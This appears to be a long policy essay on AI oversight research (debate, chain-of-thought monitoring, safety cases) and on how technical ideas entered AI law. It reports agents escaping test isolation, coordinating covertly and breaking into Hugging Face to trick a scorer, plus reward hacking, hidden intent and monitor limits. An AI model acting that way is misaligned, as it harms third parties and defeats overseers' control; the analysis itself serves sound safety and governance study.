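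Debate seems to help some weak AI judges that can see everything the debaters see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. In three pairings, debate improved the judge by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible and a developer can test it with few resources.

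The gap between judge and debater will probably widen as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games. It measured ability with Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as many points as the opponent. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate for oversight was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in finding backdoors in code and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate did best, but a method that fails almost half the time would not support a claim that answers are mostly honest. The system in the sketch is only slightly superhuman, so its gap might be smaller.

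### Staying honest, and tolerating errors

A model might answer honestly in training and differently once people rely on it. Buhl and colleagues would guard against this by continuing the training during deployment. Debates would cover every answer the system gave and every action it took, and the developer would retrain the system on the results at short intervals. In a separate check, a version of the model would debate each finished paper several times, and staff would use the paper only if it passed every time.

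The debate experiments of 2024 to 2026 did not test this arrangement. The closest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues' experiment, in which accuracy held up through continued training, but the problems all came from the same collection. A company could use its own records to document much of the evidence required for the claim, such as how often it updated each copy. But continued training would not help if the judges had a consistent weakness, because it would keep rewarding the system for exploiting that weakness.

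The remaining claim is that the setting is low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs ten bad ones to get a false paper past the checks. If one action in 1,000 is bad on average and errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. If one in 100 is bad, the chance is 54 per cent. The arrangement's safety depends on measuring a low error rate accurately.

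The experiments are far from providing such a measurement. The debate-trained Gemini model still got about a quarter of its mathematics problems wrong. The sketch's definition of honesty counts both failing at a hard problem and faking an experiment as errors, although the first is much less sinister. A system that intended harm might also concentrate its errors. An average of one bad action in 1,000 allows 100 bad actions over 100 runs, and the system might commit ten of them in one paper. Buhl and colleagues rely on resetting the datacentre to prevent coordination between runs, but accept that the system might interfere with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are so alike.

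The datacentre also has to contain the agent. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a developer would need direct evidence that its own isolation works, which debate experiments can't provide. And the argument would not cover the most dangerous uses of AI, where a single bad action could be catastrophic.

### How doubt accumulates

As with the five steps from demonstration to duty, a safety case that needs all four claims can be much weaker than any one of them. Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent confident in each claim. If the claims are independent, the reviewer should be about 66 per cent confident in the whole argument (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If they are not independent, the four doubts of 10 per cent still add up to at most 40 per cent, so confidence in the whole is at least 60 per cent. It can be as high as 90 per cent if the claims are either all true or all false.

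Each of the four claims depends on others. For example, the claim about honest answers requires a sound protocol, stable arguments and reliable judges. The table shows how quickly confidence in an argument falls as it depends on more claims.

| Confidence in each claim | Four claims, if independent | Four claims, at least | Ten claims, if independent | Ten claims, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
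| 90% | 66% | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| 95% | 81% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 99% | 96% | 96% | 90% | 90% |

The claims in the debate sketch are probably not independent. The same kind of judge supplies the rewards in training and in deployment, so a weakness in judging would undermine both the claim that answers are honest and the claim that they stay honest.

A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails, so a 34 per cent doubt about the argument does not mean a 34 per cent chance of disaster. But a regulator who accepted the case would be relying on an argument with about a one in three chance of being wrong. Even 90 per cent confidence in each claim is generous at present, because nobody can yet rule out exploration hacking.

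### Objections from safety engineering

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulation should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations. Relying on a capability test, for example, means assuming that the testers have thought of every important threat, that their tasks resemble the real danger and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart thought that developers could not yet justify many such assumptions, and that regulators should halt development when developers cannot do so. The debate sketch states its assumptions unusually well, and its diagrams leave the space for evidence blank where the researchers had none, but those gaps mean that it does not justify all of its assumptions.

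Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, judge safety cases for AI by the practice of older industries. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start by identifying hazards, change the design to reduce them, and keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have mostly borrowed the final document without the process behind it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the evidence. An AI safety case that mainly reports a lack of problems at release risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise in confirming what the company already wanted to do. The reputation that safety cases have earned in other industries also doesn't extend to such a case.

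This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to arguments that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, because debate is a way of training the model and continues during use. The criticism is more convincing about hazards. Buhl and colleagues work through research sabotage but only name two other threats, malicious code and escape from the datacentre. They also leave the copy of the model that advises staff to a separate argument, although that copy could try to manipulate the staff. They write little about how the company should be run, which Feakins and colleagues think may become more important as systems become more capable.

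Feakins and colleagues report a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. A company that has to conclude that its system is safe may well look harder for supporting evidence than for problems.

Buhl and colleagues write that the argument in their safety case sketch "is not strong with current techniques" and that its purpose is to show which research is missing. Later work gives some evidence that the sketch is useful for this purpose. Guan and Hou trained models on the protocol it had proposed, and Elasky and colleagues described their experiment as testing a narrow prerequisite for it. Others have since tested human judges. Some of these researchers might have done the same work anyway, but the sketch shows where each result fits. However,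 officials could mistake such a detailed sketch for a nearly finished safety case, especially if a company presents it without saying which research is missing.

### What a laboratory result can contribute now

Kenton and colleagues' result could already support the limited claim that a critic can help stop a model from learning to deceive a weaker AI judge. Their experiment resembles real development in that companies may well use an older model to judge a newer one, but its external validity is limited. Mathematics problems have definite answers, whereas a judge of open-ended research may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. The judge and the debaters were also similar models, and a person supervising a superhuman system might make quite different mistakes.

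A developer can narrow this gap by repeating the experiments on its own models. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers on the tasks that matter, and whether the judge checks what the critic says. They also found that a single critique gave the judge most of the benefit, which would limit the extra compute. Training with debate takes more compute, as Kenton and colleagues needed more steps to reach peak accuracy with debate than without it.

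Negative results are easier to use. One experiment showing that rhetoric sways judges cannot prove that a particular developer's judges are unreliable, but it gives a reviewer good reason to demand that the developer test them. A company that writes safety cases for training, as OpenAI now does, could list Liu and colleagues' four tactics as known threats and report how its own judges perform against them.

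Positive results on one claim raise confidence in a whole safety case by less than they raise confidence in that claim, because the case also depends on other uncertain claims. Suppose a reviewer is 30 per cent confident that training has found the best play, 50 per cent that good play means honesty, 60 per cent that honesty lasts and 80 per cent that the setting tolerates errors. If the claims are independent, confidence in the whole case is about 7 per cent. Excellent experiments that raised the second figure from 50 to 80 per cent would raise the total only to about 12 per cent. Research on exploration hacking that instead doubled the first figure would raise the total to about 14 per cent.

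Debate may be more useful as one of several arguments for safety than as the only one. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining it with tests of how the model behaves and evidence about its internal workings. If a debate argument and a monitoring argument each had a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and either was enough on its own, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one was sound. This holds only if they fail independently. A judge and a monitor built from the same model might both fail to detect the same deception.

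## What monitoring costs and what led developers to adopt it

Monitoring is further along than debate, because at least one leading developer now requires it for its riskiest work and has published an estimate of the cost. OpenAI announced the requirement in August 2026, a month after its models broke into another company's systems. The order of events helps show whether research or the break-in persuaded the company to require monitoring.

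### A method OpenAI already had

More than a year earlier, in March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had shown that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its chain of thought. This could be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reached a similar conclusion in almost every setting it studied, and rated most leading reasoning models as fairly easy to monitor.

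OpenAI used monitors in some of its own work. It added one to long-running sessions after a model had taken misaligned actions during internal use, so this monitor too was introduced after a problem had occurred. The monitor follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low severity.

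But OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the advanced models its staff were using and on its largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Other training runs and tests could go unmonitored, even when the model had access to software tools.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with each other and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

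Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers by cheating, and the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

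OpenAI was not running monitoring on the research model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Its ordinary security tools were running, though, and one of them flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board but decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

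Two employees had also warned executives, months before the incident, that OpenAI was not doing enough about security. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

The agents' reasoning contained plenty of evidence that a monitor could have flagged. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI later ran monitors over the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model, and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased during training. But OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this behaviour, so the result probably overstates what a monitor would have caught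 at the time. The staff who let the test continue in June might also have dismissed a monitor's alerts.

### The August requirement and its price

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

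OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is stricter than the practice in June, when staff could recognise an alert as genuine and still let the test continue.

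OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than training it. The overhead would be "a fifth of the machine", as Constantin describes it, only if OpenAI monitored everything its machines did. If monitored inference made up 30 per cent of the company's computation, monitoring would add 6 per cent to the total. OpenAI did not disclose the real share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

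The 20 per cent figure also excludes the disruption. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Some of this delay came from improving isolation and security, so not all of it should be attributed to monitoring.

The computation needed for a monitoring system with several stages depends heavily on how often the first stage flags a session. Suppose the first-stage classifiers use almost no computation, and an investigator uses twice as much on a session as the original model did. If the classifiers pass on one session in ten, monitoring adds 20 per cent to the original model's computation. If better classifiers pass on only one in 40, it adds 5 per cent. Research on classifiers that need little computation, such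 as the probes that McKenzie and colleagues tested, could therefore reduce the overhead considerably, provided the classifiers do not miss more of the harmful sessions. A reduction of that size could also change what a duty of reasonable practicability requires.

### Costs that the 20 per cent leaves out

A developer may also have to spend more on compute to run a model that is easier to monitor. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more inference compute, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

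In an invented example, a smaller model uses half as much computation per token as a larger one but writes three times as many tokens, so it needs 1.5 times as much computation for the same task. A monitor that adds 20 per cent would raise this to 1.8 times, which is 80 per cent more than the larger model uses without a monitor. A regulator that asked only for the monitor's overhead would miss most of that increase.

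Debate's overhead is harder to estimate this way. The extra training steps that Kenton and colleagues needed happen only once, while a monitor uses computation as long as the model is in use. Comparing the two therefore requires knowing how much computation the developer uses for training and for running the finished model, as well as how debate performs on commercial tasks.

The benefit a company gets from a given monitoring overhead can also change. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the reasoning of its Astra model is harder to monitor reliably. If a monitor still adds 20 per cent overhead but catches fewer harmful actions, the overhead per action caught has risen.

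### Guidelines for safety cases in training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines are therefore an early version of what the company hopes to require, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

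The documentation covers three kinds of safeguard. The table lists the main evidence and practices for each, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

| Safeguard | Evidence and practices in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Automated and human reviews of training data; improvements to the graders that score the model; AI agents that find and repair flawed training tasks; checks on whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour |
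| Containment | Several layers of security around the model and the systems it runs on; continuous attacks by red teams; records of agents' activity that nobody can alter |
| Monitoring | Monitors that catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour; deadlines for responding to priority alerts; an automatic pause if nobody responds in time |

Most of this evidence is about one company's training run, and engineers can collect it with existing tools. The debate safety case sketch requires much more, including proofs about what ideal debaters would do. The guidelines are therefore easier to meet, but meeting them gives less reason to expect a model to behave well in untested situations. For example, a high catch rate for known kinds of misbehaviour is only weak evidence that a monitor would catch a new kind.

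After the training team writes its safety case, someone else must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers safety in performance reviews.

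The dissent partly addresses Greenblatt's worry that safety cases make people reason worse, because it gives somebody the job of looking for problems. It might also have made the two employees' warnings harder to ignore. A veto helps less against a mistake that all the leaders share, such as underestimating a model. Everyone with a veto also works for OpenAI and may be under pressure to release models on time.

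The guidelines do include some checks from outside the training team. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to verify them. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately. After a serious misalignment incident, it should publish its findings and the changes it has made, and notify affected third parties as soon as possible.

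The automatic pause would not have prevented the mistake in June, because it applies when nobody responds to an alert in time. The staff on duty did respond, and they decided to continue. The August rule would have been more useful if the alert had counted as serious enough, because the staff could not have shown that the alert was false.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It describes the company's controls from research to public release, including isolated test environments, alignment tests, monitoring, and safeguards that block harmful activity.

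### Why OpenAI started paying

The break-in most likely explains why OpenAI announced the wider monitoring requirement when it did. OpenAI had published evidence 16 months before the break-in that chain-of-thought monitoring worked, but still left the research model unmonitored. It announced the wider requirement four weeks after admitting responsibility for the break-in.

The second reason OpenAI gave was a test result. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, which was not involved in the incident, might have reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework, because it could not rule this out from preliminary tests. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI therefore extended monitoring to all inference in which Astra used tools. This shows that a test result can persuade a company to pay for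 oversight of a model before that model has caused any harm. But OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the break-in less than three weeks earlier, and it might have reacted less strongly at another time.

The earlier research probably made the response faster. Within a month, OpenAI had expanded a kind of monitoring that its researchers had already tested and its engineers already used elsewhere. If OpenAI had needed to invent it first, the company would have had to keep more of its work on hold or resume it with weaker safeguards. It is less clear whether knowing the cost played a role. OpenAI published the 20 per cent estimate in the same post as the requirement, so there is no public evidence that the cost was known first, although the company may have had its own estimates.

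Sceptics would predict something close to this, since the company changed its behaviour after an event and had not done so in response to research alone. The hopeful view needs only a small change to allow that a demonstration may help most after something has gone wrong. Researchers would then have reason to finish and publish a method even if no company wanted it yet, because there may be little time to develop it after an accident.

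One company's reaction is limited evidence, and its closest competitor, Anthropic, reacted differently. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, but in August the company cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Anthropic may still spend just as much on monitoring, or more, since a company can monitor its models without pausing their development.

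OpenAI could also reverse a requirement it set itself. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the company's effort looked genuine, but that its strength and duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. In October, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed published an open letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and urge the company not to add to the difficulty while it relies on monitoring for safety. The letter shows that people who worked on these safeguards wanted outside auditors to check them, but it does not show that OpenAI has weakened its monitoring.

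State officials began by investigating the incident. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The published monitoring overhead may be more useful to people writing rules than the details of the break-in. OpenAI says it monitors every training run in which an advanced model uses tools, with an overhead of about 20 per cent, so other developers would find it hard to argue that nobody can do this. They could still reply that the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work, as OpenAI acknowledges, or that it would be too much for a smaller company.

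Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company now supports mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and state legislation until Congress acts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such rules as well as a safety interest. If it is already paying for monitoring, a law that made its competitors pay too would reduce its disadvantage.

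## Technical ideas that did enter AI law

No American law yet requires the kind of monitoring that OpenAI now uses. But legislators and the Code's drafters have adopted other technical ideas, some within months of publication. Five are fairly easy to trace: training-compute thresholds, dangerous-capability evaluations, company safety frameworks, security for model weights, and access to a model's chain of thought.

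### Training-compute thresholds

A law on frontier AI needs a way to decide which models it covers before anyone knows what they can do. Training compute is a convenient proxy. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its developer uses more computation to train it. A developer can also estimate the figure in advance. For a standard language model, it is roughly

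6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the EU's threshold and far below the American one.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from research institutes and AI companies, gave 10²⁶ training operations as an example of a possible threshold. Three months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of models above the same threshold to report their safety tests to the government. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, describes the order's threshold as the reference point for most American state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. The EU settled on 10²⁵, close to outside estimates for GPT-4, the leading model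 at the time.

There is good evidence that the states took their threshold from the order. The order set its threshold in "integer or floating-point operations", and Davis Wright Tremaine use the same phrase in describing the Illinois law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold survived in state law. It is less certain that the order took the threshold from the 2023 paper. Executive orders don't cite research, and 10²⁶ was a round number a little above the largest known training runs, so officials could have chosen it without reading the paper.

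A compute threshold is easy to adopt partly because it determines only who has duties, not what those duties are. It also goes out of date. The Code's chairs, in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. New York's legislators added a separate test for models distilled from larger ones, probably because of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but later dropped it.

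### Dangerous-capability evaluations

These evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone plan a cyberattack. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that ARC Evals, the group now called METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. Two months later, in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test both what a model can do and what it tends to do, and use the results to decide whether to train or release it.

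Five days before Britain's international summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine practices for developers. Many leading companies had already promised six of them in July, including evaluation. At the summit, governments and companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing models. The AI Act made evaluation a duty in 2024, and the Code set out the details.

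The Code's vocabulary is good evidence that research influenced it. The Code requires evaluations to cover a model's "capabilities" and "propensities", the distinction Shevlane and colleagues drew. It also mentions "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test, and "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Lawyers would be unlikely to come up with these terms themselves. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair of the working group on technical risk mitigation and Anderljung as a vice-chair of the one on governance. Both co-authored the 2023 evaluation paper.

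### Company safety frameworks

In September 2023 METR proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". A developer would state in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous under its current safeguards and what better safeguards it would then need, and would promise to pause if it didn't have them. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier and thanked METR for its help, so it is unclear whether the proposal or the company's practice came first.

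The British government included the idea in its October list as "responsible capability scaling". It recommended thresholds specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested that a company might accept a risk only once it was "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from British safety law. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, leading companies (20, by CSIS's count) signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish such frameworks.

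Having a framework then became the first commitment in the Code and the main duty in California's SB 53. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. The evidence of influence is stronger here than for compute thresholds because every step has a public document.

The promise to pause weakened as it entered AI law. Under the Code, providers set their own criteria for going ahead. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its thresholds and safeguards and to follow its own framework, but doesn't specify when the developer must pause.

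### The RAND report on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In May 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They described 38 ways to steal weights, sorted attackers into five levels of ability, and proposed five levels of security to match.

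The Code names the report as an example of guidance against which providers can compare their security. It also borrows a definition from the report without naming it, which is stronger evidence of influence than the citation, though a count of citations would miss it. The Code describes one kind of attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with major existing infrastructure but no existing access to the target. RAND's definition of its middle level of attacker is almost the same, with the budget in dollars.

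The Code's security measures also resemble RAND's recommendations, such as tracking every copy of the weights, limiting who can access them and guarding against insiders. Much of this is standard security practice, so the shared definition is better evidence of RAND's influence.

RAND's report was easy for drafters to use because it specified which attackers each level of security was meant to stop and what a company would have to do to reach that level. Oversight research has no comparable scale for rating monitors by the capability of the misbehaving models they can withstand.

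### Chain-of-thought transparency

Of the technical ideas that entered AI law, the Code's treatment of written reasoning is the closest to oversight methods. The Code has provisions on evaluators' access to the chain of thought and on reporting less legible reasoning. It also lists, as an example of a safeguard, removing training data that might make written reasoning unfaithful.

Some research came out too late to be a source for the Code. The Commission published the third draft on 11 March 2025 and the final version on 10 July. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, the best-known joint statement on the subject, came out on 15 July. But Bengio co-wrote it, so its ideas could have reached the drafters before it was published.

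Earlier work could have informed the text directly. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues, and a team at Anthropic led by Tamera Lanham, found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer. OpenAI's paper on detecting reward hacking appeared on 10 March 2025, the day before the third draft, and the chairs accepted comments on that draft until 30 March. OpenAI also found that penalising a model for its bad reasoning could teach it to hide its intent. The final Code gives a similar example of a safeguard's limitations, noting that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify.

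None of this proves that a particular paper led to a particular clause. The third draft's Commitments don't show when the wording entered, because the chairs put the technical detail in separate documents. Still, the terms match, the dates fit, and the chair of the relevant working group knew the research.

### SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

SB 53's general approach, like some of its parts, has a traceable source. Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* when he vetoed SB 1047, and the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) mention the report by name. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the law adopts key elements of the report. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the organisations behind the bill. The failure of SB 1047 also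 influenced the approach. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that state bills then put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

Large developers must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and internal governance. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

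One of the ten topics is relevant to oversight methods. A developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer could describe using a monitor or debate, but the law sets no standard for how well either must work.

In the first major test of the incident rules, California said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The Code, by contrast, calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, although it is unclear whether EU law covers incidents during testing.

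New York and Illinois followed California's template but differed on outside checks. The table shows what happened to the requirement for these checks in each state, according to CSIS.

| State | Independent evaluation or audit of developers |
|---|---|
| California | Added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final vote; developers only disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
| New York | In the original RAISE bill; removed after fierce opposition |
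| Illinois | Kept as a binding duty |

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. New York also dropped its whistleblower protections. Illinois went further than either state and tried to protect its audits from later federal legislation. All three laws let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own.

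### Turning disclosure into firmer practice

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. The state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), treats the law as a first stage. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. This evidence is meant to help legislators avoid acting too early, on weak evidence, or too late, after serious harm has occurred. Singer and colleagues think the result depends on choices California makes now, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be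 and how officials sort through incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

The level of detail a law requires matters most for oversight methods. A developer can satisfy a loose requirement by writing that it monitors its agents. Under a stricter requirement, it would have to report what share of the agents' actions the monitor reads, how many planted attacks the monitor caught, how much computation it used and who designed the attacks. Outsiders could compare these figures with published results. California could ask for them without deciding which method is best. If several developers reported similar figures, legislators would have a basis for a minimum standard.

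### Rules that followed events

Federal policy in 2026 responded more to events than to research. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring government review of such models before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. But the government also imposed a binding rule within about two months of the restricted release. On 12 June, it used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for people who were not US citizens.

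The White House accord followed on 29 September, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) adds internal monitoring to the list and notes that the accord leaves room for federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

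In December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The evidence that the break-ins led to the accord is mostly the timing. The accord's contents were older. California and New York had both considered outside checks in 2025, and Illinois had required audits ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The break-ins seem to have made federal officials willing to act on ideas that were already available. The standards are due four months after the accord, which is too little time to develop a new oversight method. They could include a monitor with published costs and test results, but almost certainly not debate.

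### What set the successful ideas apart

The next table compares the five ideas with debate and with weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model's labels train a stronger one.

| Idea | Can officials measure it? | Main cost | Did developers already do it? | Main promoters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Yes, from training records | Almost none | They already tracked their compute | Governance researchers, the Biden administration |
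| Capability evaluations | Partly; tests can miss abilities | Staff and compute; the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations | Yes, at some leading companies | METR, Google DeepMind, the British government |
| Safety frameworks | Whether one exists, but not easily whether it is good | Little to write, more to carry out | Yes | METR, Anthropic, the British government |
| Security for weights | Partly, through inspections and red teams | Modest against ordinary criminals, very high against states | In part | RAND |
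| Chain-of-thought access | Access, yes; faithfulness, only partly | Little for access; more if it limits how developers train | Models wrote out their reasoning, but some companies hid it | Company researchers, Bengio |
| Debate | A judge's accuracy, but not yet a trained model's honesty | Several model outputs per question and longer training | Only in published research | Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI |
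| Weak-to-strong training | Only on tasks with known answers | Cheap labels, but some loss of ability | Only in published research | An OpenAI team that the company dissolved in 2024 |

An idea's age doesn't explain whether it entered these texts. The 10²⁶ threshold went from a paper to an executive order in three months, RAND's report reached the Code in 14 months, and company frameworks became compulsory in California within two years. All three were much faster than the five to ten years Weiss expected. The debate method has been public for eight years and appears in none of these texts.

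The simplest explanation is that lawmakers adopt what developers already do. CSIS's comparison supports this, since the modest bills that mirrored industry practice passed and the most demanding ones failed. Safety frameworks fit this explanation best, because California largely required companies to do what the leading ones had already promised.

Existing practice makes a rule easier to pass, but legislators sometimes go further, and companies may resist a duty to do something they can already do. Illinois required yearly compliance audits, which were not standard industry practice. The Code's drafters gave outside evaluators access to hidden reasoning and to versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, and kept a duty to use such evaluators despite the industry's objection that it went beyond the AI Act. Developers can shut down their own models, but the shutdown duty in SB 1047 was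 among its most controversial provisions, and the later state bills left it out.

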